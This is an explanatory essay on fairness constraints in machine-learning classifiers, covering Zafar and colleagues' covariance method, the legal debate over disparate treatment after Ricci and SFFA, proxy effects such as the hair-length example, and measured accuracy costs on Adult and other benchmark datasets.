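Separate cut-offs for each group lose the least accuracy, but they require the employer to look at each applicant's sex or race before deciding. Zafar and colleagues ruled that out from the start. Their argument for a group-blind classifier runs as follows:

1. Using a person's group to decide about that person is disparate treatment.
2. A classifier that never receives the group cannot use it.
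3. Training can use group membership to limit disparate impact, so a classifier that trains with it and decides without it satisfies both criteria.

Zafar and colleagues also judged rival methods by whether they need the sensitive feature of every new person. They faulted Kamishima and colleagues' penalised logistic regression on this ground. In their experiments, that method did about as well as the covariance constraint, slightly worse on the Adult data and slightly better on the Bank data.

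The argument works if "using" group membership means taking it as an input, but much of the dispute is about whether that is the right meaning.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Ricci

Zafar and colleagues cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* as a warning that correcting for group membership can become reverse discrimination. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates as a group scored higher than Black candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that throwing out the results was disparate treatment. To justify it, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that the exam violated disparate-impact law, which it lacked.

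*Ricci* fits the argument badly. New Haven held white and Black candidates to the same standard and discarded everyone's results, but the Court still called this disparate treatment because race was the reason. An employer that adds a parity constraint when training a classifier also changes one rule for everyone because of how the old rule affected different groups. A plaintiff could therefore use *Ricci* against the method that Zafar and colleagues cite it to support.

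Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues for a narrower reading, in which the Court protected particular firefighters, some of whom had spent considerable time and money preparing for an exam the city had announced it would use. The Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. It also seemed to approve of New Haven's earlier precautions, such as oversampling minority firefighters when designing the written exam and putting minority members on every panel for the oral one.

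If this reading is right, it matters a great deal when an employer trains the constrained classifier. Training it before inviting applications amounts to designing a test. An employer that scores its applicants, dislikes the selection rates, then retrains and scores the same people again is much closer to what New Haven did.

### Parity through revealing features

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) challenge the idea that withholding group membership from a classifier prevents disparate treatment. They use the term "disparate learning processes" for methods that use group membership in training but not in making decisions. When sex is not an input, such a method can raise women's selection rate relative to men's only by rewarding features more common among women or discounting those more common among men.

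In the limiting case, the other features reveal the group completely. Suppose the application form asks for a title, and every man enters Mr and every woman Ms. Sex is then a function of the features, *z* = *g*(*x*), and for any rule *f* that uses sex there is a group-blind rule that makes the same decision about everyone:

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x,\,g(x))$$

A classifier that never receives sex as an input can then apply the cut-offs that were best for parity in the earlier example, 0.6 for everyone called Mr and 0.4 for everyone called Ms. This satisfies the technical definition, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be no less legally suspect than a rule that uses the sex column directly.

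An employer with worse motives could use the same trick. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* gives the example of a promotion algorithm that does not use sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave. Deliberately excluding a group through such proxies is unlawful, as Kim agrees, even if the finished model never uses group membership as an input.

### Why group-specific cut-offs win at equal selection rates

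Features usually reveal group membership only in part, and a classifier that cannot see the group then loses accuracy. Lipton and colleagues prove that a group-blind rule is never more accurate than the group-specific cut-offs that select the same share of each group. The two are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

The proof looks at the people about whom the rules disagree. Both rules select the same share of women, so the women whom only the cut-offs select are as numerous as the women whom only the blind rule selects. But everyone whom only the cut-offs select is above the women's cut-off, and everyone whom only the blind rule selects is below it. The same holds for the men. The cut-offs therefore choose people who are more likely to be suitable, and the difference in accuracy is

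$$2m\,\big(\bar p_{\text{cut}}-\bar p_{\text{blind}}\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

Here *m* is the share of all applicants that only the cut-offs select, $\bar p_{\text{cut}}$ is their average probability of being suitable, and $\bar p_{\text{blind}}$ is the same average for applicants that only the blind rule selects.

The earlier example, in which the company could no longer see applicants' sex, shows how large this loss can be. Both rules selected half of each sex. Among the men, only the cut-offs select those with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, and only the blind rule selects those between 0.5 and 0.6. Among the women, the corresponding ranges are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each sex, the average probabilities in the two ranges differ by 0.3. Since *m* is 12.5%, the blind rule's accuracy is 7.5 points lower, at 62.5% instead of 70%.

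The result still holds under a "do no harm" condition, which forbids taking a favourable decision away from anyone in the disadvantaged group. It assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities. Lipton and colleagues accept that unrepresentative data can make the advantage hard to achieve in practice.

### Hair length and graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial job applicants to show what happens when features partly reveal group membership. Each applicant had two features, years of work experience and hair length. Women had longer hair and averaged 5 years of experience, compared with 11 for men. Past recruiters had looked only at experience. The formula for their decisions gave an applicant with 9 years of experience a 5% chance of being hired and an applicant with 12 years a 99% chance.

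Lipton and colleagues then trained a classifier with the covariance constraint, using Zafar and colleagues' code. It selected women at 105% of the men's rate, which is close to parity, but it did so by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

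At a covariance limit of zero, longer hair has to make up exactly for the men's six extra years of experience. Average hair length in the simulation is 17.5 for one sex and 7.8 for the other, so each unit of hair is worth about seven months of work. (The printed formulas attach the longer hair to the more experienced group, but the text and the figure describe the opposite.)

Lipton and colleagues admit that few employers record hair length, and the constraint relied on it because the data had only one other feature. In a dataset with dozens of features, the constraint could spread the same compensation over many of them, making it harder to notice.

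Their second study used about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university, collected over 11 years. Faculty reviewers had judged whether each applicant was above the bar, and men's and women's admission rates were within 1% of each other. Lipton and colleagues therefore added bias by changing the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. They kept half the records for testing. A classifier trained to guess sex from the features, such as country of origin, interests and test scores, had an AUC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

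The covariance constraint raised the ratio of selection rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. It mostly changed decisions about people near the decision boundary. It newly rejected 43 applicants, including five women whose other features resembled the men's. Many of the newly accepted applicants were men whose features resembled the women's.

For comparison, Lipton and colleagues started from the unconstrained decisions and reversed those that improved the ratio most for each bit of accuracy lost. They rejected men just above a probability of 0.5 and accepted women just below it, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each sex. At the same accuracy as the covariance method, the ratio was 78.3%, and it rose to nearly 100% with a loss of less than one further point of accuracy. The separate cut-offs also kept the order of applicants within each sex, and no woman lost a place.

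The difference between 77.6% and 78.3% is small enough to be chance, since it comes from one split of the data with no margin of error. It is more telling that the cut-offs could reach full parity, but the study cannot show how much of the covariance method's shortfall comes from its blindness to sex. Some of it may come from the covariance proxy, which left large gaps in Lohaus and colleagues' experiments even at a limit of zero, so another group-blind method might have come closer to parity. The five rejected women are better evidence against blindness itself, because any method that has to infer sex from other features will mistake some women for men.

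### What blind parity rewards

A group-blind constraint works better when the features predict group membership more accurately. Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives employers a reason to collect features that predict sex or race but have nothing to do with the job. For example, a company that wanted parity but could not use sex as a feature would benefit from recording hair length.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, consider the incentives such a rule would give applicants. In the admissions data, an applicant's subfield is correlated with sex. A blind parity rule therefore favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A policy meant to help women thus disadvantages women in machine learning, the field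 where they are scarcest. Women who understood the rule would have a reason to apply to subfields where women are already common.

This argument is based on incentives, not observed behavior. Nobody in the study changed subfield, and applicants rarely know how a classifier weighs their features. But neither accuracy nor the selection-rate ratio would reveal the harm it describes, since a university could reach perfect parity overall while its machine learning group became more male.

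Fazelpour and Lipton trace the problem to a habit of measuring the gap between the world and an ideal, then closing it without asking what caused it. The covariance constraint measures how much lower women's scores are on average. It does not distinguish a biased reviewer from a difference in experience, or identify which of them the university is responsible for.

### The case for staying blind

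The law may not allow an employer to use the theorem's more accurate rule, which sets separate cut-offs for each group. Title VII forbids "race-norming", which means adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race on employment tests. Kim notes that a model built on résumés and past records might not count as an employment test, and that the ban does not extend beyond hiring and promotion. Even so, Kim expects cut-offs chosen to produce proportional outcomes to conflict with the Supreme Court's hostility to quotas. A company that cannot use separate cut-offs has to choose between a blind classifier with a constraint and one without.

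Some fields allow classifiers to use group membership. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) note in *Repairing without Retraining* that using sensitive features for prediction is accepted in medicine, and that American law permits lenders to use age in credit scoring. They add two ethical conditions: the different treatment should not harm the group it affects, and people should have a reason to reveal their group voluntarily. Their method changes only the inputs for the disadvantaged group, and it meets the no-harm condition only on average, so it may still harm some members.

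An employer may also not know each new applicant's group, or may not be able to store it, and then it cannot apply a separate cut-off to each group. A classifier that doesn't use group membership needs no group data to make decisions, but the employer still needs that data to train the classifier and to check selection rates among new applicants.

Blindness can also be defended as a rule of procedure, even if it leads to worse outcomes. A blind classifier guarantees that a man and a woman with the same features get the same decision, and separate cut-offs break that guarantee by design. The value of the guarantee depends on the features. The company in the hair-length example could truthfully tell a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience that her sex was not an input, but not that her qualifications had decided the matter. Fazelpour and Lipton, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth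 Anderson, add that even if a just society would be blind to race, race-blind rules may not be the way to get there from an unjust one.

Zafar and colleagues' limits for individual people could have prevented some of the harm within groups by protecting women in the training data whom the unconstrained classifier accepted. But those limits do not restore the order of applicants within each sex, so a long-haired man could still rank above a better-qualified man with short hair.

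### Is training with group data disparate treatment?

All of this assumes that the blind classifier is at least lawful, a point on which legal scholars disagree. Kim describes one camp, represented by Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach, that considers such classifiers "just right" because they use race in training but not in making decisions. Vendors of hiring software advertise their products on similar grounds.

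Others think the constraint itself needs a justification. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), Jason Bent asks whether an employer may use race in a promotion algorithm to counteract the disparate impact that a race-blind version would have. According to Kim, Bent concludes that a race-aware fairness constraint probably is disparate treatment, and that the employer's best defence is to call it voluntary affirmative action. For that defence, the employer must show a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, and its plan must not unnecessarily trammel other employees' rights. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang reach a similar conclusion about government agencies under the Equal Protection Clause. An agency would have to tie its correction to its own past discrimination, which few agencies will want to document.

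Kim objects to both arguments because attention to race is not always discrimination. Dropping a feature because it reflects customers' racial stereotypes removes an unfair obstacle, and no white applicant was entitled to the advantage the feature gave. But Kim calls the status of methods that adjust a model automatically until the disparity disappears "quite uncertain". Kim expects a model to be more vulnerable the more it seems built to produce proportional outcomes regardless of anything else. The covariance constraint is near the more vulnerable end of this range, because it includes no reason for reducing any particular feature's weight.

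Kim's second defence concerns causation. A rejected white applicant has to show that the designer's attention to race caused the rejection. But there is no single correct model to compare with, because designers can build many equally good models and removing one person from the training data can change another person's result. This defence works less well for the covariance method than for most, because that method starts from an unconstrained classifier trained on the same records as the constrained one. Comparing the two classifiers identifies the people who lost a favourable decision, just as Lipton and colleagues could count 43 of them.

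The question has become more pressing since 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* examines whether institutions may still pursue diversity through rules that never mention race. It opens with an exchange from the oral argument in which Justice Kagan observed, and the challengers' lawyer agreed, that much constitutional doctrine treats using a proxy designed to achieve the results of a forbidden classification as another way to violate the Constitution.

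In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel adopted a strict version of this idea. It said that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group who lose as a result. On that view, a parity constraint on race is disparate treatment regardless of how the finished classifier makes decisions. The legal support for this is weaker than the wording suggests, because one of the two authorities cited is Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case about a selective high school in Virginia, which is not law. The opinion also cites a 2011 appeals court decision that extended *Ricci* to sex, so constraints meant to help women may be no safer legally than constraints on race.

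Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, apply the same worry to machine learning. They imagine an employer that finds its screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to one with a smaller gap and lower accuracy. They warn that courts could view either response as racially discriminatory under the reasoning of *Ricci*. They see the risk growing since *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 voting-rights decision that came close to requiring proof of intentional discrimination before a state may draw districts with race in mind. Banks and colleagues think courts should not extend this reasoning to efforts to reduce inequality, and they acknowledge the narrower reading of *Ricci*. *Callais* did not change employment law.

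The value of withholding group membership from the classifier therefore depends on how courts define disparate treatment. If it means classifying individuals by group, the 2017 design has a real legal advantage over separate cut-offs, and an employer may reasonably accept lower accuracy to get it. If acting to change the balance between groups is enough to count as disparate treatment, the 2017 design is as open to legal challenge as separate cut-offs and is also less accurate.

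Even then, *Ricci* leaves employers a defence under Title VII if they have the required strong basis in evidence, although the Court did not decide whether that would satisfy the Constitution. A second model that is equally accurate but less unequal would help supply that evidence, because it would be a less discriminatory alternative. A constrained classifier that loses several points of accuracy would help much less.

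## The accuracy cost measured on real data

Published results differ on how much the covariance constraint reduces accuracy, and on whether it works at all. On the Adult census records, Zafar and colleagues used it to make men's and women's selection rates nearly equal, while Lipton and colleagues found that it changed almost nothing. On credit card records, it produced a classifier that was less accurate than one that gives everyone the same prediction.

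### The original tests

Zafar and colleagues used the Adult data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, comparing women with men. They used the Bank data to predict who subscribes to a term deposit, comparing clients aged 25 to 60 with all others. They split each dataset at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, did this five times and averaged the results. Without a constraint, the classifiers performed as follows:

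| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | Selection rates | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 84.6% | 8% of women, 26% of men | 18 points | 31% |
| Adult, support vector machine | 84.7% | 8% of women, 25% of men | 17 points | 32% |
| Bank, logistic regression | 91.1% | 6% of those aged 25 to 60, 25% of others | 19 points | 24% |
| Bank, support vector machine | 91.0% | 5% of those aged 25 to 60, 23% of others | 18 points | 22% |

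All four classifiers fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and a classifier that made no errors would too. In Adult, 11% of the women and 31% of the men earn more than $50,000, a ratio of 36%. In Bank, 10% of the clients aged 25 to 60 subscribed, compared with 34% of the others, a ratio of 30%. Any classifier that satisfies demographic parity on these data must therefore misclassify some people.

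Tightening the covariance limit narrowed the gap on both datasets, and the gap was roughly zero when the covariance was zero. On Adult, the gaps in the training and test data were almost identical, so the constraint had not overfit the training data.

Of the three rival methods that Zafar and colleagues tested, group-specific thresholds gave the best trade-off between accuracy and parity on both datasets. This method and Kamishima and colleagues' penalised logistic regression both require each person's group to make decisions. Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling, the only one of the three that doesn't, performed worst.

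### The loss in proportion

A classifier that rejects everyone also has a gap of zero. It is right about 75.2% of the people in Adult and 88.7% of those in Bank, because that many have a negative label. Logistic regression therefore gains only 9.4 points on Adult and 2.4 on Bank from everything it learns. The accuracy cost is easier to judge as a share of this gain:

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{\text{accuracy without a limit}-\text{accuracy with the limit}}{\text{accuracy without a limit}-\text{accuracy of rejecting everyone}}$$

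Zafar and colleagues report exact accuracies near parity only for classifiers that use the sensitive feature. They added that feature to the inputs of the constrained logistic regression so that they could compare their method with group-specific thresholds on equal terms.

| Classifier that uses the group | Accuracy | Gap | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, covariance constraint | 83.9% | 9 points | 7% |
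| Adult, thresholds set for a similar gap | 84.0% | 7 points | 6% |
| Adult, thresholds set for parity | 82.8% | 1 point | 19% |
| Bank, covariance constraint | 90.8% | 1 point | 13% |
| Bank, thresholds set for parity | 90.9% | 0 points | 8% |

Near parity on Adult, the thresholds lower accuracy by 1.8 points, almost a fifth of the unconstrained classifier's gain over always predicting the majority class. This amounts to about 12% more mistakes. Narrowing the gap from 18 points to 7 lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, and narrowing it from 7 to 1 lowers it by another 1.2, because the classifier's least certain decisions change first.

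The Bank percentages are less certain, because the accuracies are rounded to a tenth of a point and the whole gain is only 2.4 points. Because of rounding alone, the true loss from thresholds could be between about 4% and 13% of the gain.

For the group-blind classifier, which the 2017 method was designed to produce, Zafar and colleagues show accuracy only as a curve. The other results still give a rough range for its loss on Adult. Thresholds had the best trade-off of all the methods, so the blind classifier presumably lost at least a fifth of the gain near parity. The chart's accuracy scale starts at 79%, so if the whole curve fits on it, the loss was at most about 60% of the gain. Zafar and colleagues describe the loss as often small, which is true only of the lower end of this range.

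Adult is also a favourable dataset for a blind method. One of its features records whether a person is a husband or a wife, so a classifier that isn't given the column for sex can still tell many of the men and women apart.

### Why parity looks cheap on Bank

The favoured group in Bank has only 1,978 members, less than 5% of the clients. Lowering their selection rate from 25% to 6% closes the gap between the groups and changes 0.9% of all decisions, so accuracy can fall by at most 0.9 percentage points. A small loss of accuracy on Bank is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall under parity between groups of similar size. In Adult, where women make up about a third of the records, closing the gap means changing at least 5.8% of all decisions.

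The result reverses if nobody in the favoured group may lose a favourable decision, as in Zafar and colleagues' version with individual limits. The selection rate for clients aged 25 to 60 must then rise to at least 25%, or about 9,800 people. Only 3,970 clients in that group subscribed, so at least 5,800 of the selections would be wrong. Accuracy could be at most 86%, lower than if the classifier rejected everyone.

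A bank might still prefer that classifier, because rejecting everyone would leave it with no one to call. Accuracy is a poor measure of what the bank wants because it counts an unnecessary phone call as heavily as a missed subscriber, and the data contain so few subscribers.

### A conflicting test on five datasets

Lipton and colleagues ran Zafar and colleagues' method on five public datasets. They trained on half of each dataset, tested on the other half and reported the highest ratio the method could reach. They then calculated the ratio that group-specific thresholds could reach at the constrained classifier's accuracy. The groups are women and men in Adult and Credit, and married and unmarried people in the other three.

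| Dataset and task | No constraint | Covariance constraint | Thresholds at the same accuracy | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 85% accurate, ratio 31% | 85% accurate, ratio 29% | ratio 53% | 76% accurate |
| Marketing, subscribing | 89% accurate, ratio 82% | 89% accurate, ratio 102% | ratio 100% | 88% accurate |
| Credit, defaulting | 82% accurate, ratio 88% | 74% accurate, ratio 85% | ratio 100% | 78% accurate |
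| Employees, leaving | 87% accurate, ratio 65% | 86% accurate, ratio 69% | ratio 100% | 84% accurate |
| Customers, leaving | 80% accurate, ratio 49% | 79% accurate, ratio 84% | ratio 100% | 73% accurate |

(The last column follows from the group sizes and label rates that Lipton and colleagues report. Their table seems to mix up the two groups in some rows, so a few of these figures could be off by up to a point.)

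The method worked well on Customers, where the ratio rose from 49% to 84% while accuracy fell by about one point. On Marketing, it reached parity with no visible loss of accuracy, but both classifiers selected only 3% or 4% of each group, so a change of a fraction of a point in a group's selection rate was enough to move the ratio by 20 points. On Employees, the method had little effect.

On the Credit dataset, both accuracy and parity got worse under the constraint. The unconstrained classifier predicted default for 10% of one group and 12% of the other, while the constrained one predicted it for 21% and 25%. The gap grew from 2 points to 4, and accuracy fell to about 4 points below what a classifier would achieve by predicting that nobody will default.

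The parity constraint is unlikely to cause a drop in accuracy this large. A classifier that ignores every feature gives both groups the same mean score, so it satisfies even a covariance limit of zero. The training problem is convex, and a solver that finds the true minimum must reach a training loss no higher than this trivial classifier's. Lower training loss does not guarantee fewer mistakes, but a shortfall of 4 points suggests that the solver failed. Credit data often combine large sums of money with small numerical codes, and some solvers stop too early if such features aren't rescaled.

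Lipton and colleagues attribute the result to the method, which is an approximation with no guarantee of accuracy, and they call the details specific to the implementation. But the method is approximate because it uses covariance in place of selection rates. That can explain why a gap in selection rates remains, but not why a classifier is less accurate than one that always gives the same answer.

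### What could explain the Adult results

The conflicting results on the Adult dataset are harder to reconcile. Zafar and colleagues brought the gap in selection rates close to zero, but in Lipton and colleagues' test the two groups' rates only moved from 8% and 25% to 7% and 24%.

Lipton and colleagues used a version of the data with 32,561 records, and Zafar and colleagues used one with 45,222. The difference in size is an unlikely explanation, because both versions come from the same census file and give the unconstrained classifier almost the same accuracy and selection rates.

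The way the groups were coded is another possible cause. Lipton and colleagues name women as the protected group in Adult, but the figures they list for that group match those for men. Swapping the groups only changes the sign of the covariance, and the 2017 method limits the covariance in both directions, so the swap should make no difference unless the program enforced only one of the two limits.

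A gap could also remain because the covariance is a weak proxy. On Adult, however, Lohaus and colleagues found such a gap only with curved boundaries, and Lipton and colleagues used logistic regression, whose boundary is straight. A problem with the solver or its settings is therefore the most likely explanation here too. The covariance that the constrained classifier reached would be close to zero if the proxy failed and further from zero if the solver did, but Lipton and colleagues do not report it.

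Zafar and colleagues report that straight and curved boundaries gave very similar accuracy and disparity on Adult and Bank, which also conflicts with the results of Lohaus and colleagues. Regularisation may account for this, since Lohaus and colleagues found that the constraint has little effect on a flexible classifier when regularisation is weak. Zafar and colleagues chose the regularisation strength for the unconstrained support vector machine and kept it for all the constrained ones. They note that choosing it separately for each covariance limit could improve the results.

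Lipton and colleagues' main point still holds despite these doubts, because it concerns the thresholds. On four of the five datasets, thresholds reached parity at an accuracy no higher than the constrained classifier's, which on Marketing, Employees and Customers was within a point of the unconstrained classifier's. The exception was Adult, the dataset that researchers use most and one of those where parity lowers accuracy more. Thresholds there reached a ratio of only 53% at 85% accuracy. This agrees with Zafar and colleagues' finding that parity on Adult lowers accuracy by almost two points even when the classifier can use sex.

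### How much the share varies

With curved decision boundaries, Lohaus and colleagues' group-blind method, SearchFair, lost about 6% of the gain on the CelebA photographs and 14% on the Dutch census, but 57% on COMPAS, 90% on the American communities data and all of it on Adult.

Thresholds lost only a fifth of the gain on Adult, so the total loss there is due more to the method, and perhaps to not using sex, than to parity itself. The communities figure is easier to explain: the unconstrained gap was 67 points, so the features that predicted crime must also have largely predicted group membership.

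The covariance constraint also did poorly on COMPAS. With a linear boundary, the constrained classifier was only about 4 percentage points more accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

### Independent comparisons

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, built an open test bed that runs every method on the same prepared data and the same random splits. They included the 2017 method along with those of Feldman, Kamishima, and Calders and Verwer. Their five datasets were Adult, the German credit data, two versions of COMPAS, and the exam results of the 118 firefighters in the *Ricci* case. They split each dataset at random ten times, using two thirds of the records for training.

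No method was best across the datasets on either accuracy or fairness. Each method's measured fairness also varied considerably between random splits of the data, which earlier papers had apparently not mentioned. Some of this variation is sampling error. If a test set contains 100 women and a classifier selects half of all women in the long run, the measured selection rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. The entire *Ricci* test set has only about 39 people.

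Data preparation also affected the results. Friedler and colleagues found that Feldman and colleagues' repair method, followed by a support vector machine, was consistently more accurate when race was recorded as two categories instead of several. They suggest that the repair preserves more information when each group has more members. Two teams can therefore get different accuracies for the same method on the same dataset without either making a mistake.

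In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison, testing 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data, again with 70% of each dataset for training. Three of the variants came from Zafar and colleagues: the covariance constraint, the reversed version that caps the loss of accuracy, and the extension to error rates.

Every method improved the fairness measure it targeted, but its effect on other measures was unpredictable. On the Adult dataset, methods that targeted equal selection rates lost much more accuracy than those that targeted equal error rates. The unconstrained classifier's selection rates for men and women were far apart, but its error rates were already similar, so the methods that targeted error rates had little to correct. The reversed version of Zafar and colleagues' method was an exception because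 its user limits the accuracy loss in advance.

Islam and colleagues found that most methods, with a few outliers, gave similar results whichever records they trained on. Friedler and colleagues had found more variation between random splits. The choice of datasets may explain part of the difference, since the smallest dataset had 1,000 people in Islam's study and 118 in Friedler's.

The later study also measured the running time each method adds to ordinary logistic regression, using up to 31,000 Adult records and up to ten features on a laptop-class computer. Methods that adjust a finished classifier's decisions were generally the fastest. For methods that change the training, such as the covariance constraint, the added time depended more on the number of records than on the number of features. Zafar and colleagues had no trouble with running time on their own datasets, but note that standard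 solvers may not work well when the data do not fit in memory.

### Training on damaged records

Islam and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the COMPAS training data, in the records of half of the African-American defendants and a tenth of the others. In one version they swapped age with the number of prior convictions. In another they rescaled the number of convictions and added noise to the ages. In a third they deleted the values for race and reoffending and used standard software to fill them in.

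Most methods that change the data or the training lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy. The covariance constraint lost only 2% to 4%, partly because it had already lost a lot of accuracy on the undamaged COMPAS data, as it did in Lohaus and colleagues' experiments.

Methods aiming for equal selection rates usually stayed within 5% of their original fairness score, while those aiming for equal error rates fell 8% to 20% below theirs. Islam and colleagues suggest that a target for selection rates still makes sense when the records are wrong, whereas error rates depend directly on correct predictions. This is a practical argument for demographic parity when an employer has unreliable records, but it is based on a single dataset and artificial errors.

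### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Islam and colleagues found that methods which adjust decisions after training were on average 2% to 5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness target. This appears to contradict the tests by Zafar and colleagues, in which one such method, group-specific thresholds, did best.

The two studies tested different adjustments. In the later study, the only adjustment that targeted equal selection rates reversed decisions at random within a band around the decision boundary. Group-specific thresholds change decisions in order of probability, so a poor result for random reversals is not evidence against them.

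In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), André Cruz and Moritz Hardt examined two more general problems with how papers compare fairness methods. First, the methods often use different underlying models, so a new method with a better model can look better at every level of parity even when its way of enforcing parity is worse. Second, the methods often reach different levels of parity, so one may be more accurate only because it leaves a larger gap between groups.

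"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compares fairness methods by first removing the constraint from each trained classifier. This step, called unprocessing, takes the classifier's scores and chooses the thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring parity. The resulting accuracy measures how good the underlying model is, so that methods can be compared when their models are equally good. Across thousands of trained models, no method did better than taking the most accurate unconstrained model and adjusting its thresholds by group.

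The finding concerns error-rate parity, so it does not automatically apply to equal selection rates, though the theory of demographic parity suggests a similar result. It is of little use for a classifier that is not allowed to use group membership when making predictions, because such a classifier cannot apply group-specific thresholds. In that setting, the only alternatives to the covariance constraint are other methods that make predictions without group membership.

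Zafar and colleagues' comparison avoids both problems better than most. Their constrained classifier and the thresholds both start from logistic regression, and on Adult they chose the thresholds to give a gap similar to the constrained classifier's. The two methods then differed by only 0.1 points in accuracy and 2 points in the gap.

### The trouble with Adult

The Adult dataset appears in almost every test so far, which is a weakness of the whole literature. Its records come from a 1994 survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, a high income at the time. Zafar and colleagues report that 75% of the people in the data earn less than that, including 89% of the women and 87% of the Black people. Predicting a low income for every woman is therefore right 89% of the time, so a classifier gains little accuracy by learning which women earn more.

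Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt, John Miller and Ludwig Schmidt examined the effect of Adult's $50,000 income threshold in *Retiring Adult* (2021). They reconstructed the dataset with people's actual incomes so that they could change the threshold and repeat the experiments. The size of the disparity and the apparent success of the methods for reducing it both changed with the threshold, so results on Adult depend partly on the choice of $50,000.

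"Retiring Adult" (2021) proposed new datasets from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. They cover all the states and several years, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health coverage. The income task, ACSIncome, has about 1.7 million records for 2018. With this much data, chance differences between random splits matter far less, even for small groups.

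Results on the new data also transfer poorly between states. When Ding and her co-authors trained a classifier in one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and disparity could rise or fall. A classifier that satisfies parity in California may not do so in Michigan, and testing it on a random split of California's records would not reveal this.

Other common datasets have problems too. Friedler and colleagues split the German credit data by age at 25, because an earlier analysis had found the most discrimination at that cutoff. This split makes the dataset a harder test, but the resulting gap is not typical of how lenders treat younger applicants. In the *Ricci* data, the label records only whether a firefighter's combined exam score reached 70. A classifier given this score can be right every time, so any decision it changes for parity counts as a mistake.

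### Estimates of the best possible trade-off

Comparing methods with each other does not show how far all of them are from the best possible result. Sharma and colleagues' 2026 method is meant to show this by estimating the best accuracy at each gap. They tested it on artificial data, on Adult, and on CIFAR-10H, a collection of photographs each labelled by about 50 people. The share of people who chose a label serves as its probability.

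Sharma and colleagues compared their estimate of the optimum with four other methods. The first three were the reductions method with exponentiated gradient and two newer methods, OxonFair, which adjusts the thresholds of a trained model, and Fairret, which adds a smooth fairness penalty to training. Averaged over five runs, all three had higher error than the estimated optimum at a given gap, on both Adult and the photographs. The fourth, MIFPO, often produced a lower curve than their estimate. They explain that MIFPO computes a different lower bound, which real classifiers may be unable to reach, so a method far from that bound isn't necessarily bad.

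Several methods fell well short of the optimum even with no limit on the gap, so part of their distance from the best curve is unrelated to parity. Cruz and Hardt found the same problem in comparisons between methods.

The estimate for Adult deserves caution because the true probabilities are unknown, and Sharma and colleagues estimated them with a logistic regression. Suppose that model gives some people a 95% chance of a high income when only 85% of them have one. The estimated error rate for selecting these people will be 5%, but the actual rate will be 15%. An overconfident model therefore makes the lowest possible error look lower than it is, and even the best classifier will make more errors than the estimate.

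The photographs have better probabilities but no social groups, so the researchers divided the kinds of object in them in two ways, such as into animals and artefacts, and used one division as the label and the other as the sensitive feature. This is a reasonable test of the mathematics, but it cannot show how much accuracy an employer or a lender would lose by enforcing parity. The estimates also assume that the classifier uses group membership. The best classifier that doesn't use it may be much less accurate, so an employer that is not allowed to use sex should not expect to reach this curve.

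### From test data to real decisions

The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. No one receives a job or a loan on the basis of that prediction, so an accuracy of 82.8% instead of 84.6% has no direct meaning for an employer. To learn how much accuracy it would lose by enforcing parity, an employer would have to repeat the test with its own applicants, measure of success and number of vacancies. It would also have to trust that its labels are correct, an assumption made in all these tests.

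A test on credit data from past borrowers also leaves out the applicants the lender rejected, who are the people a parity constraint is most likely to affect.

Applicants also respond to the rules, and managers can overrule a classifier. If they override its offers to women more often than its offers to men, equal selection rates on the test data will not lead to equal hiring rates. None of these experiments studied a classifier in use, and Friedler and colleagues noted in 2018 that organisations had not yet widely adopted such methods.

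Finally, researchers report averages over several splits of the data, while an employer uses one classifier on one set of applicants. Suppose a classifier selects men and women at the same long-run rate of 50%, and 60 of each apply. More than a fifth of the time, the lower selection rate will be less than 80% of the higher one by chance alone, and the employer will appear to fail the four-fifths rule.

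## Accuracy judged against biased labels

The accuracy losses in the previous section are all measured against recorded labels, which are often the decisions of the people the classifier would replace. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues assume that such labels may be biased against a group but still carry some information about the true labels, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. They use the recorded labels to measure how much accuracy is lost by imposing parity. If those labels are wrong mainly for one group, this loss measures how far a classifier departs from past decisions, including the unjust ones.

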